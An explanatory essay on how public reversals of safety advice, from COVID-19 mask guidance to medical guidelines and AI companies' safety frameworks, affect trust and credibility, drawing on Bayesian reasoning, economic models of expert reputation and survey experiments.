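# Public reversals of safety advice and their effect on a field's credibility

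## What counts as reversing safety advice, and what credibility means

Organisations that advise the public on dangers sometimes have to reverse their advice. At the end of February 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, wrote on Twitter that people should "STOP BUYING MASKS" (quoted by PBS) and said that masks did not protect the general public from the new coronavirus. On 3 April, Adams told a White House briefing that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, now recommended cloth face coverings in grocery stores, pharmacies and other places where people could not keep their distance. He explained that recent studies had shown that people without symptoms could pass the virus on.

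Did the change make people less likely to trust the next piece of advice from Adams and the CDC? Would they have lost more trust, or less, if they had simply edited a web page? Nutrition scientists and paediatricians have faced the same questions, and organisations that advise on the risks of artificial intelligence have faced them more recently. Most of the research concerns medical advice, and its results are hard to compare without a few distinctions that people blur in ordinary speech.

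### Open and quiet reversals

Public guidance means advice or published safety commitments that an organisation can expect outsiders to rely on. The organisation reverses its guidance when it recommends against what it said before or no longer stands by it.

Rewording a recommendation doesn't reverse it if doctors are still told to do the same thing, so many edits to guidelines don't count as reversals. *Updated recommendations*, an assessment of guidelines from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England, examined why NICE had replaced 33 recommendations. New evidence accounted for 21 and a change in writing style for 11.

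Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021) use a narrower definition in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*. They counted a reversal only where a medical society advised against a practice it had earlier recommended and did not put a new recommendation in its place. Across successive editions of guidelines on 129 digestive disease topics, published between 1990 and 2019, they found 11 reversals. The mask change would not count under this definition, because officials first advised against masks and then recommended them. People who had gone without masks on official advice would hardly care about the difference, so a count like this is best read as a minimum.

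An organisation reverses itself openly when it does four things:

1. It announces the change.
2. It names the old advice.
3. It gives the reason.
4. It tells people what to do now.

In a quiet reversal, the organisation edits the old advice, removes it or stops repeating it, without saying that anything has changed. Adams's statement at the briefing had all four marks of an open reversal, including the instruction to leave surgical masks and N95 respirators for health workers. Naming the old advice matters because it keeps circulating. PolitiFact, for example, corrected a Facebook post from 27 April 2020 that still repeated the CDC's earlier position.

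Many cases have some of the marks and lack others. Vernooij, Martínez García and colleagues (2017), in *Updated clinical guidelines experience major reporting limitations*, checked 60 updated medical guidelines from 2015. Readers could tell all 60 from their earlier versions, but only because the study required this for inclusion. The makers of 37 (62%) explained why they had updated. Only 16 (27%) labelled each recommendation as new, modified or unchanged and noted deletions, and 23 (38%) reported and justified the changes to recommendations. A doctor using one of the 44 unlabelled guidelines would have to compare two editions to find out what, if anything, had changed. Most of these changes were surely not reversals, so the figures show how guideline writers handle revision in general. Better practice is possible, since NICE marked the status of its recommendations in all nine updated guidelines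 in the assessment of its work.

The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman found the same habit on public health websites, where a page keeps its address and shows the date of its last revision but seldom shows what changed. He calls this updating "in the dark of night" in *8 things US pandemic communicators still get wrong*, a 2021 commentary for CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. Sandman says officials also avoid owning mistakes by leaving the error uncorrected, announcing the change but misstating the reason, or denying that they ever held the old position. An organisation can give a false reason and still show all four marks, so checking whether the reason was real requires investigation beyond any checklist.

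### Why advisers change their advice

New evidence is the most familiar cause of reversals. In 2010 the American College of Gastroenterology suggested the drug pentoxifylline for severe alcoholic hepatitis, based on one trial. Gholami and colleagues record that the College withdrew its support in 2018, citing nine other trials and two meta-analyses.

An adviser may also reverse its advice because it misread the evidence it already had. Public health officials long told people that flu vaccination was 70% to 90% effective. According to CIDRAP, that figure came from early studies of healthy young soldiers and did not hold for most people in most years. An adviser may also respond to new circumstances without any new science. In April 2020, during a blood shortage, the Food and Drug Administration announced that gay men could give blood after three months of abstinence instead of twelve.

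The remaining cause is a change of aim, or political pressure. In November 2025 the CDC changed its public position on vaccines and autism, after years of following the scientific consensus that no rigorous evidence links the two. Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026) lists this among several vaccine policy changes that came from the top of the US government.

An audience has good reason to treat the causes of a reversal differently. If the evidence is new, the old advice may have been the best anyone could give, and if circumstances changed, it may even have been right. Misreading the evidence reflects badly on the adviser's competence, though admitting the mistake is a sign of honesty. Political pressure does the most damage because it also removes the reason to believe the new advice.

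The philosopher Elise Woodard (2025), in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, examines what others can infer when an individual changes their mind. The change suggests that the person has given the question more time, corrected a mistake or met considerations that others have missed, though it is not direct evidence about the matter in dispute. These inferences depend on reasons having driven the change, which counts for little if the person was bowing to social pressure or stood to gain. Because outsiders rarely see motives, Woodard proposes giving more weight to a change of mind that hurts the person who makes it than to one that benefits them. The test is imperfect, since people also join cults at great harm to themselves. Woodard also notes that making it less harmful to admit a change of mind would encourage more people to do so, but each admission would then be weaker evidence.

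The argument needs care when applied to organisations, because a committee can adopt a new position after its membership changes, even if nobody on it has changed their mind. Organisations also have a motive to cite new evidence whatever the true cause, since it is the most flattering explanation. Sandman accuses public health agencies of doing this over airborne spread of the coronavirus, when in his view the relevant data had been available for some time. Causes can also be mixed. A shortage of masks for medical workers was among the reasons for the advice that Adams reversed, as NPR's *Why There Are So Many Different Guidelines For Face Masks* (2020) reported within days of the change. Sometimes a reader cannot tell the cause. Ten of the 11 reversals that Gholami and colleagues found came with new evidence. In the other, on the use of a heart catheter in acute liver failure, the medical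 society cited no study either for the original advice or for dropping it.

### Trust, credibility, compliance and deserved trust

Trust is an audience's willingness to rely on an adviser, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate the adviser's competence and honesty. Credibility is how much an adviser's statement changes what the audience believes. Compliance is whether people do what the adviser recommends. An adviser deserves trust if relying on that adviser is a good idea, regardless of what the audience thinks.

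Suppose that a water company tells residents their tap water is safe, and then tells them to boil it. One resident complies fully, because boiling water is much less trouble than getting ill. But she now rates the company as less competent, so her trust in it has fallen. A month later the company gives the all-clear. Before the scare, this assurance would have raised her confidence that the water was clean from 80% to 99%. Now it raises it from 80% to only 90%, so the company has lost credibility with her. Whether it deserved her trust is a separate question. It did if it tested the water every day and warned people within the hour, and in that case her new low rating is mistaken. If it withheld a bad result for a fortnight, her earlier high rating was mistaken.

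Real audiences split in much the same way. In *Shifting medical guidelines*, Lyons, Merola and Reifler showed 1,263 people in the UK either the standard advice to finish a course of antibiotics or a reversal telling them to stop when they felt better. People who read the reversal were more willing to stop early, by 19% of the length of the scale. They rated doctors and medical researchers no lower than the other group did. Lyons and colleagues call this rating credibility, but it averages judgements of trustworthiness and expertise, which makes it a measure of trust. But people who read the reversal were also less inclined, by 6% of the scale, to follow medical researchers' guidelines on other issues in future. A survey that asked only about antibiotics would have missed this effect.

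Reported mask wearing in the United States rose by 12 percentage points within days of the April 2020 recommendation, according to *Mask-Wearing Increased After a Government Recommendation* (2020). Public trust in the CDC fell by about 10% between May and October, according to survey data from the research institute RAND, cited by ASAHP, an association of health professions schools. Too much else happened in those months to attribute the fall to the mask recommendation, but the figures show that compliance with one recommendation is a poor guide to how people regard the adviser half a year later. Compliance and trust are still connected, since mask wearing rose by 17 points among people who strongly trusted infectious disease experts.

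*Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* (2025) distinguishes credible experts, who are likely to be believed, from trustworthy experts, who deserve to be believed. Surveys cannot measure whether trust is deserved, and discussions of "restoring trust" often skip that question. According to the paper, trustworthy experts admit uncertainty and disagreement, revise their views when the evidence changes, and are open about the value judgements in their recommendations. An expert can be credible without being trustworthy, as in the paper's example of one who vouches confidently for a new vaccine while data on rare side effects are still coming in. That confidence may win trust for a time, but lose it later if the vaccine proves less safe than the expert claimed.

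A fall in trust after a reversal is not always harmful. If the adviser had overstated its case, people who now trust it less are judging it more accurately. An organisation that cares only about its trust ratings might do best to hide its reversals well, so the case for openness has to rest partly on what an organisation owes its audience.

Compliance also doesn't prove trust, since people may follow advice because they fear a penalty or because the step is easy. The same paper uses the philosopher Matthew Bennett's term "recommendation trust" for the narrower case in which people act because the adviser told them they should. An adviser with no power to compel anyone depends almost entirely on this kind of trust.

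### Communities that study a risk and campaign on it

In a research-driven advocacy community, the same people and organisations study a risk and press others to act on it. Public health is the largest example. Another is the physicists who helped build the atomic bomb and campaigned for its control in the years after 1945. The same people tend to take on both roles because, when a risk is new, few people understand it, and many of those who do began studying it because it worried them. Their findings prevent no harm until a government, a company or the public acts, and at first nobody else has much reason to press for action.

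The roles also conflict, because a researcher has to be ready to drop a conclusion on which a campaigner has built a case. In an account for CIDRAP, Sandman says that people in public health have long chosen what to tell the public by what will get them to protect their health. He warned clients for decades that this put the field's credibility at risk. Those who conceded the point had a good reply. They could document the lives that their not-quite-honest messages had saved, and Sandman admits he had little evidence that the messages were eroding trust. He thinks the pandemic has since provided that evidence. The question needs data because the benefit of a slanted message is often visible at once, while any loss of trust comes later and is hard to trace to its source.

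AI safety is a younger community of this kind. Its members work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI systems, whether from people misusing them or from the systems acting in ways their developers did not intend and cannot stop. Its research groups include METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control. 80,000 Hours gives career advice, including on whether to take a job at an AI company. Forecasters such as the AI Futures Project estimate when AI will reach given levels of ability, and people and governments rely partly on these dates to plan their work and policies. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are partly members of this community and partly targets of its campaigns. They publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that set out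 which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

These frameworks count as public guidance because outsiders rely on them, but they contain promises as well as advice, and a promise is harder to take back. A career adviser who changes a recommendation after learning something new has done what readers would want. A company may have an equally honest reason for dropping a safety commitment when circumstances change, but people ask for commitments so that they will hold in that situation. Even a good explanation does not undo the loss to a regulator or an employee who relied on the commitment.

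## What a change of advice tells a rational audience

A shopper who heard in February 2020 that masks did not protect the public, and the opposite in April, could not judge the studies behind either piece of advice, but did learn that the adviser had changed position. Economists and statisticians have a standard method, Bayes' rule, for working out how much that change should affect trust in the adviser. The observer compares how often a good adviser would change its advice with how often a bad one would, and shifts belief towards the kind more likely to have done so. A "rational" audience here means one that follows this rule.

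### A worked example

Suppose an adviser faces a hard question, and an observer thinks the adviser is equally likely to be competent or weak. Competent advisers get the answer right on the first try 70% of the time and correct 80% of their errors. For weak advisers, the figures are 50% and 20%.

Suppose an audience faces 100 competent advisers and 100 weak ones. Thirty of the competent advisers start out wrong, and 24 of these correct themselves. Fifty of the weak ones start out wrong, and 10 correct themselves. An observer who sees a correction is therefore seeing one of 34 advisers, 24 of them competent, so the observer's belief that the adviser is competent should rise from 50% to about 71%. If a journalist exposes the error while the adviser still stands by it, the adviser is one of 46, only 6 of them competent, and that belief should fall from 50% to about 13%.

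On an easy question, competent advisers might be right at first 95% of the time. If the other figures stay the same, only 5 of the 100 competent advisers start out wrong, and 4 of them correct their advice. The same correction now lowers the audience's belief that the adviser is competent to about 29%.

| What the observer sees | Belief in competence, hard question | Belief in competence, easy question |
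|---|---|---|
| Right first time | 58% | 66% |
| Error, then correction | 71% | 29% |
| Error exposed, no correction | 13% | 2% |

A correction is evidence that the adviser was wrong and that it noticed. Noticing counts in its favour equally on easy and hard questions, but being wrong counts against it far more on easy ones. With these figures, the two effects cancel out when a competent adviser would get 87.5% of such questions right the first time. The result also depends on weak advisers rarely correcting themselves. If they corrected half of their errors, a correction on the hard question would leave belief in the adviser's competence at 49%, almost where it began.

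In both columns, an adviser who corrects an error keeps more credibility than one whose error others expose. This would hold at any level of difficulty, provided that competent advisers correct a larger share of their errors than weak ones do. The comparison is only with exposure, however, and an adviser whose error nobody discovers looks the same as one who was right.

Arguments about whether a reversal was forgivable are therefore often arguments about how hard the question was. After a reversal, every adviser would like people to think it was very hard. Advisers can warn people beforehand that a question is hard, but a weak adviser can say this about any question. Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, study why experts so seldom admit ignorance, even when someone can later check their predictions. They find that uninformed experts can say "I don't know" without too much damage to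 their reputations if someone also checks whether the question was answerable. This suggests that an adviser's claim that a question was hard is more credible when outsiders can confirm it.

The example also assumes that the observer knows the old advice was wrong and the new advice is right. Usually the observer sees only that the advice has changed. Suppose weak advisers also abandon 20% of their correct advice, and competent ones 2%. On the hard question, an unexplained change then raises the observer's belief that the adviser is competent only to 56%, because half of the changes weak advisers make are for the worse.

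### When a change of mind signals talent

Real advisers also know that people are judging them, and they adjust what they say. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates new information, since bold moves suggest good information. Later the manager becomes too reluctant to change course, because each change is evidence of past mistakes.

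Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, showed that a change of mind can instead be a sign of ability. A company owner hires a consultant to say whether a project is good. The consultant is either smart or mediocre and knows which, but the owner does not. The consultant reports once on early evidence and again after receiving better evidence. The owner decides whether to invest, then learns whether the project was good and sets the consultant's next fee based on a revised opinion of their ability. Smart consultants have more accurate evidence at both stages, and mediocre consultants' early evidence is no better than a coin toss.

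If everyone reported honestly, the owner would think best of a consultant who was right twice, then of one who was wrong and then right, then of one who was right and then wrong, and least of one who was wrong twice. Unlike on the hard question above, a correction never earns more credit than having been right all along, because in Li's model keeping a right answer takes as much skill as correcting a wrong one.

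A mediocre consultant whose second piece of evidence contradicts the first therefore gambles by repeating the first report, which leads to the best possible record if it is right and the worst if it is wrong. When smart consultants' evidence improves faster, they decline this gamble because they trust their later evidence much more than their earlier evidence. Mediocre consultants trust the improvement less, and they repeat themselves too often. Li gives an extreme case in which only one consultant in a thousand is smart and the mediocre ones' second piece of evidence is 90% accurate. If the smart consultants' early evidence is 95% accurate, the mediocre ones still repeat their first report, which is no better than a coin toss, about half of the time when their two pieces of evidence conflict.

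This behaviour changes what the owner can infer before the truth comes out. Suppose smart consultants' evidence is right 80% of the time at first and 90% later. Their two pieces of evidence conflict 26% of the time, compared with 50% for mediocre consultants. If everybody reported honestly, mediocre consultants would change their minds about twice as often, and a change would be a sign of lower ability. But if mediocre consultants suppress more than 48% of their changes, they change their minds less often than smart consultants do, and a change becomes a sign of higher ability.

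Li finds that mediocre experts suppress this much when clients pay disproportionately more for an expert they think is excellent, as they might when a wrong decision would be disastrous. Li's examples include wars, political reforms and preparation for natural disasters. In routine work, such as short-term sales forecasts, consistency may remain the better sign.

Two of Li's conditions are doubtful for organisations that give safety advice. If mediocre experts' evidence improves faster than smart experts' evidence, and the smart experts' early evidence is good, both groups repeat their first report and the second adds no information. If experts do not know how able they are, consistency always signals ability, and an agency facing a new hazard may well not know how good its judgement is.

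One remedy is to ask for advice only once, after all the evidence is in. Experts then report their latest evidence honestly, but their early evidence is lost. Asking for both opinions at the end does not recover it, because experts give their final answer twice. Li concludes that asking for both an early and a late report is better when the decision calls for very precise information. In an emergency, waiting also leaves the public without advice in the meantime.

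Experiments confirm that people reward consistency and that this can make it useless as a guide to accuracy. In an experiment reported in *Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011), people estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in two texts, knowing that the number was the same in both. Other participants, shown only the gap between each person's two estimates, then hired one of two estimators for a similar task. Three-quarters of the 32 employers picked the more consistent estimator. That choice was reasonable judging by a control group with no employers, in which people with closer estimates were also more accurate. But when estimators knew that an employer would judge them, the average gap between their estimates fell from 54 to 17, and the link between consistency and accuracy disappeared. Falk and Zimmermann (2017) later published this line of work as *Consistency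 as a Signal of Skills*.

In a second experiment in the working paper, 54 people guessed the number of peas in a bowl. Some had to hand in a first guess before they saw the average guess of an earlier group, which was useful information. They moved less towards that average than people who had not yet committed to a guess, and they earned less as a result.

Agreement among colleagues can make this worse. Lukyanov (2025), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, extends Li's approach to two forecasters. In his model, a forecaster who learns that a colleague agrees may ignore new evidence against their shared view. The best policy in the model is to reveal only some agreements before forecasters revise. The gain is small, about three more correct decisions per thousand in one example, and few research communities could keep their members' opinions secret.

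### Why experts who want to look accurate shade the truth

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that experts who care about looking accurate usually won't say exactly what they believe. ("Cheap talk" is economists' term for statements that bring the speaker no direct gain or loss.) In the paper's model, an audience judges an expert by comparing what the expert said with what happened.

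Suppose the public thinks a piece of advice is 80% likely to be correct, and an expert whose private evidence is right 70% of the time finds evidence against it. The expert should still think the advice is 63% likely to be correct. An expert who wants to look accurate therefore does best to endorse the advice and keep quiet about the contrary evidence, although the public would have learned something from it. In this simple case, honest reporting is possible only if the public's initial belief lies between 30% and 70%.

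When evidence comes in finer gradations, experts can almost never be fully honest. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples, experts lean towards what everyone already expects, because an extreme forecast would make them look badly informed. A rational audience allows for this and is not misled on average, but it learns less than the expert knew.

An organisation that spends years persuading the public of something strengthens the public's belief in it and makes contrary evidence harder for its own experts to report. If the organisation reverses its advice anyway, the audience can infer that the evidence for the change was probably strong, provided the organisation was trying to be accurate.

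It is less clear whether a good reputation helps. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, find that experts with higher reputations need stronger evidence before they will give risky advice. Li finds that an expert everyone already believes is smart may report honestly, because one report can hardly change that belief. Public agencies seldom have reputations that secure, so the first result seems to fit them better.

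### Choosing between an open and a quiet reversal

An adviser can also try to hide the change from the audience. Suppose the adviser loses 10 units of trust by reversing openly, 40 by reversing quietly and being exposed, and none if nobody notices. If the chance of detection is *p*, the adviser loses an average of 40*p* units by reversing quietly, which is less than 10 only when *p* is below 25%. These figures are invented, but the threshold for any others is the trust lost in an open reversal divided by the trust lost in an exposed quiet one.

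An exposed quiet reversal differs from the uncorrected error in the worked example because the adviser found the mistake, which is evidence of competence, but then hid it, which is evidence of dishonesty. Most of the 40 is therefore lost trust in the adviser's honesty. On a hard question, an open correction may even raise trust, in which case hiding it makes no sense, however small the chance of being caught. The temptation to hide a correction is greatest when the question was easy and the mistake is embarrassing.

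Web archives, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, keep dated copies of public pages, and page trackers alert their users when the wording changes. Both make detection more likely, and archived copies also give people years to find the change. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone will notice, the total chance passes 25% in the sixth year, or in the third year if the annual chance is 10%. A dated copy also makes the change hard to deny, which probably makes exposure more damaging and so lowers the 25% threshold. Someone still has to look, though, and an obscure technical recommendation may have nobody watching it, unlike an AI company's best-known safety policy.

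An archive can show that advice has changed, but not whether the old advice was wrong, and with safety advice that may never become clear. Lashkery and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation without a Control Group*, model an adviser who warns that a project needs an expensive, intensive approach. If the workers follow the warning, the project succeeds whether or not the warning was right. Only workers who use the standard method find out if it was, so people learn less about whether the adviser deserves their trust the more they trust it. In this model, occasional reviews eventually expose a poor adviser, but that can take a long time. An adviser who has been too cautious can therefore expect people to notice its changes of advice sooner than its error.

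The 25% threshold applies to an organisation that bears all the losses itself, but its leader may bear only part of them. A leader with an even chance of leaving before anyone discovers a quiet reversal expects to bear only half of the loss of 40, so a quiet reversal is better for that leader if the detection rate is below 50%. For the field as a whole, the threshold falls to 12.5% if exposure would also cause other organisations to lose a total of 40 and an open reversal would cause them no loss.

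A leader who is about to leave also has less reason to fear an open reversal. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) argues more generally that experts near retirement have the weakest career concerns, so a client may prefer an older expert who is willing to risk being wrong. A leader who can announce a change on the way out has much less to lose than one who will still be there to face the criticism. The leader who stays on for a while has a motive to edit the advice quietly if they expect to be gone before the edit comes to light.

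### When another person's change of mind is evidence

Besides showing something about the adviser, a reversal may be a reason to reconsider the subject itself, which is Woodard's main concern. Woodard argues that someone whose opponent once shared her view should feel more pressure to reconsider than if neither had ever held the other's view. Such a person cannot assume that her opponent never understood her reasons, because he once found them convincing and gave them up anyway. His change of mind does not show what persuaded him, so her best response is usually to look into the question again before adopting his view.

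People who still believe the old advice have more reason to listen to an agency that used to give it than to a lifelong critic. An agency that reverses itself quietly gives up this advantage, because it doesn't remind its audience that it once held the old view. This is a reason to reverse openly even if no one would notice a quiet reversal.

Woodard sets out several ways to check whether a change of mind deserves this weight, besides asking who gains from it. The person must have made up their mind in the first place, and an apparent shift in a group's opinion may only be a shift in what its members dare to say. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, declared his support for the polio vaccine at US confirmation hearings in 2025. Woodard describes this as one of several reversals that seemed designed to win Senate votes. Even sincere people may invent good reasons afterwards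 for changes that had other causes. A change of mind deserves more weight if the person is an expert in the subject, and less if they have a history of switching views erratically.

Several people who reach a new view independently provide more evidence than several who follow one another. If one safety organisation reverses its advice and nine others copy it within a month, the nine may add very little evidence.

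### What the models leave out

The experts in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model want people to think they are well informed, and those in Li's want the fees that come with such a reputation. Neither have a stake in what the audience then does. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that a reputation for having the right preferences is a separate matter, which other economists have modelled. That reputation is often the main issue for public guidance, because an audience may accept that an agency is competent and still suspect it of changing its advice to suit a government or a campaign.

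Political loyalties complicate the inference further. Kozlowski and Van Gunten, in *Are economists overconfident?*, analysed the answers of 51 economists at seven elite American universities. Those whose views followed an ideological pattern expressed more certainty, but only on questions close to the divide between free markets and government intervention. On such questions, an expert's confidence partly reflects their political side. Audiences also take sides, so people who believe that an agency follows the evidence will see a reversal as a correction, while those who believe that it follows orders will see it as giving in to pressure. Both groups can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still disagree more than they did before.

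The models also deal with predictions and findings, which are good if they match the facts, whereas a promise is good if the organisation keeps it. Falk and Zimmermann remark that breaking a promise is a particularly obvious form of inconsistency. If reliable organisations keep 90% of the promises that require a sacrifice and unreliable ones keep 30%, a single broken promise lowers an observer's confidence that an organisation is reliable from 50% to 12.5%. New evidence excuses a broken promise only if it is important enough that reliable organisations would often have broken the promise too. An AI company that withdraws a safety commitment will usually argue that circumstances had changed this much, and an outsider then has to judge what a reliable company would have done in its place.

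## Experiments that show people a change of advice

An audience that reasons by Bayes' rule may think better or worse of an adviser who changes position, and only experiments can show which real people tend to do. Researchers choose at random who reads about a change. If the people who read about it then rate the adviser differently from those who didn't, the reading is the likely cause. Comparing people who noticed the mask reversal with people who missed it isn't enough, because those who noticed may have followed the news more closely or already distrusted the CDC.

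### Reminders that pandemic advice had changed

*A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment run in October 2020. The researchers paid 300 people in Canada and the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read four short passages about COVID-19. Some participants read that the advice had stayed the same, and others read that it had changed. In the first version of the mask passage, officials had recommended masks "months ago" and still did. In the second, they had advised against masks months ago and now recommended them. Either version could be true, depending on which month the reader had in mind. The other passages dealt with distancing, spread by children and spread by people without symptoms, and the two versions of each were almost as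 closely matched in wording.

Participants then rated scientists and public health authorities on seven-point scales. Those who had read about changes rated the authorities' expertise 0.47 points lower. They also rated the authorities 0.31 points less trustworthy, though this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). They rated scientists 0.44 points lower for expertise and 0.36 points lower for trustworthiness, and both differences were significant.

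These effects came from a weak treatment. The two groups' ratings of how much health recommendations had changed differed by only 0.43 points, presumably because everyone had lived through the same eight months. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a reminder, and people who learn of a reversal for the first time may react more strongly.

The effect on people's intentions was less consistent. In Canada, participants who read about changes were less willing to download the government's contact tracing app, which warned users of possible exposure to the virus. Their average fell from 3.16 to 2.41 on a five-point scale. In the United States, the average barely changed (2.32 against 2.39). Canadians were asked about a real national app, COVID Alert, and Americans about "a contact tracing app" in general. The recruitment rules had also been stricter for the early Canadian participants,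 so the gap may have little to do with nationality. This analysis included only 222 people after the researchers excluded those who already had the app or couldn't install it. Intentions to get vaccinated did not differ detectably, but more than 80% of participants already said they probably or definitely would.

The main weakness is that no participants read a neutral passage. Part of the 0.47 may therefore be a reward for consistency rather than a penalty for change, and the data don't show how much.

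### Telling people beforehand that advice will change

Gretton and colleagues' second study, with 1,399 Americans in November and December 2020, tested whether forewarning could prevent the damage. Some participants read a 98-word message before the passages, explaining that science proceeds by discovery and that better evidence can replace the best evidence of the day. It included the instruction "Imagine what this would mean if you were a public health authority", and ended with the point that if an authority always follows the best science, "these recommendations will end up changing". The researchers presented the message as a comprehension task to give people a reason to read it carefully.

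| Average answer | No forewarning, advice consistent | No forewarning, advice changed | Forewarning, advice consistent | Forewarning, advice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities' expertise (1–7) | 5.30 | 4.91 | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| Authorities' trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.17 | 4.80 | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Intention to get vaccinated (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.79 | 3.87 |

Among people who did not see the forewarning message, reading about changes lowered expertise ratings by 0.39 points. Among those who saw it, people who read about changes gave ratings 0.10 points higher than people who didn't, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between these two effects (the interaction) was 0.49 points for expertise (p = 0.001) and also 0.49 for trustworthiness. For vaccination intentions it was 0.28, but that analysis was exploratory, and the result was only just significant (p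 = 0.048) and no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Among people who read about changes, forewarning also made the authorities seem less biased and their recommendations more useful.

The table also shows a drawback of forewarning, which closed the gap in expertise ratings partly by lowering the ratings of authorities whose advice had *not* changed, from 5.30 to 5.01. Adjusted for other factors, that loss was 0.30 points, while authorities who had changed their advice gained 0.19, which was not quite significant. The results for trustworthiness were better. Authorities who had changed their advice gained 0.31 points, and the others lost 0.18, which could be due to chance.

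An adviser who issues a forewarning does not know whether the advice will change. If these estimates are taken at face value, forewarning raises the adviser's expected expertise rating only if the chance of a change is above about 61% (0.30 divided by 0.49), and the expected trustworthiness rating only if it is above about 37%. Both thresholds are rough because two of the four numbers behind them are not statistically significant. They still suggest that a prominent notice on the pages where change is likely is better than a standing notice on every page that "advice may change".

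The word "forewarning" is also too strong for what the study tested. Most participants already knew that advice on masks had changed, so the message came before a reminder of the change, months after the change itself. The result suggests that a late explanation may still help if an adviser gave no warning. It is weaker support for warning people three months before a reversal, because they would have to remember the warning for that long. Gretton and colleagues also note that their message came from researchers, and that people might dismiss the same words as an excuse if they came from the officials who were changing their advice. They suggest that one communicator could give the warning and another the new guidance.

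A much larger experiment found less benefit. *Policy Revisions During Crisis* (Hartmann, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 10,500 people in Germany. Inconsistent advice lowered the government's perceived credibility and competence, regardless of people's prior trust in it. Telling participants about the scientific process, and that changes in recommendations are normal, had a positive but not statistically significant effect. Even divided among several groups, a sample of that size should reveal effects far smaller than the half-point swing in the American study. Such explanations may therefore help a little, but an adviser shouldn't count on them to make up for the lost credibility.

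The antibiotics experiment by Lyons, Merola and Reifler also tested a warning that advice might change. Half of the participants read an extra sentence saying that medical advice is "contingent on the best current evidence and may evolve over time". It changed neither their ratings of doctors and researchers nor their willingness to follow the advice. Lyons and colleagues also checked whether participants had taken the sentence in, and those who had read it answered no differently from those who had not. They concluded that the sentence was too subtle. The experiment is a fair test of the one-line disclaimer that organisations often put at the bottom of a page, but it provides little evidence about warnings that people notice.

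All three warnings were general remarks about how science works. An adviser can instead state how uncertain a particular finding is. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of pandemic research, reports that this can also soften the reaction to later changes.

### A president's earlier statements and revised projections

In *When guidance changes*, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey (2021) measured credibility more directly than ratings of an adviser do. In early April 2020 they showed about 1,900 Americans the CDC's latest projection of coronavirus deaths and recorded how far each person moved their estimate towards it, with money at stake. Beforehand, some participants had read examples of President Trump playing down the threat, while others had read neutral statements about the virus. Gretton and colleagues add that everyone then read statements in which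 Trump acknowledged the danger, so only the first group saw a contradiction.

People who saw the contradiction were less likely to revise their estimates in response to the projection, and they reported lower trust in the government. The financial incentive makes it harder to dismiss this result as mere disapproval. The inconsistent statements were Trump's but the projection was the CDC's, so participants apparently discounted one part of the government because of what another part had said.

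The design cannot show whether participants objected to the inconsistency or to the original error. Trump's early statements conflicted with his later ones, but by April they also conflicted with what participants could see for themselves. A president who had played down the virus and never changed his mind might have lost as much credibility, or more. Testing this would have required another group that read about an official who was wrong and never changed position. The earlier worked example treated corrected and uncorrected errors separately, so an experiment that mixes error with correction cannot test its predictions.

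Gretton and colleagues' passages have a milder form of the same problem. Anyone who advises against masks and then recommends them must have been wrong at least once, unless circumstances changed in between. Participants whose passage described consistent advice saw no error. Both studies therefore compare an adviser who reversed position with one who was apparently right from the start, and hardly any theory predicts that the first would look better.

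Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on how officials and scientists presented COVID-19 projections. They found that playing down a projection's uncertainty could raise support for science-based policies in the short term, but that a later reversal of the projection could reduce this gain or even lower trust in science. Sandman warned his public health clients about this pattern, though the cautious wording of the result suggests that trust did not fall every time. A projection also differs from a recommendation, because people who acted on a wrong recommendation have more to be angry about than people who read a wrong forecast.

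The same experiments also tested the effect of politicians criticising scientists. Criticism from Democrats damaged trust more than criticism from Republicans. One explanation is that Americans expected Republicans to criticise pandemic science and so learned less when they did. If this is right, the effect of a reversal should also depend on who draws attention to it, with the most damage coming from critics who usually support the adviser.

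### Why the antibiotics reversal did not lower ratings

The British antibiotics experiment found no clear fall in ratings. Its best estimate is a fall of 1.3% of the scale, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about 3.5%. In Gretton and colleagues' second study, people who read about changes without forewarning gave ratings more than 6% of the scale lower, so too little data in the British experiment does not by itself explain the difference between the two results.

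The comparison groups may be part of the reason. In the British experiment, both groups read that there had been disagreement in the news about when patients should stop treatment, and then read what experts now agreed on. If hearing about a dispute lowers people's opinion of experts, it would have done so in both groups and would not show up in the difference between them. The American comparison group, by contrast, had read four passages in a row about how steady the advice had been.

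The source of the message also matters. Lyons and colleagues thought it would be unethical to attribute an invented reversal to a real organisation, so their message came from unnamed "medical experts". Participants then rated doctors and medical researchers in general. Because no particular body had reversed its advice, there was nobody obvious to blame. Gretton and colleagues asked about scientists and health authorities specifically in connection with their COVID-19 recommendations, a judgement that a few reminders could more easily shift.

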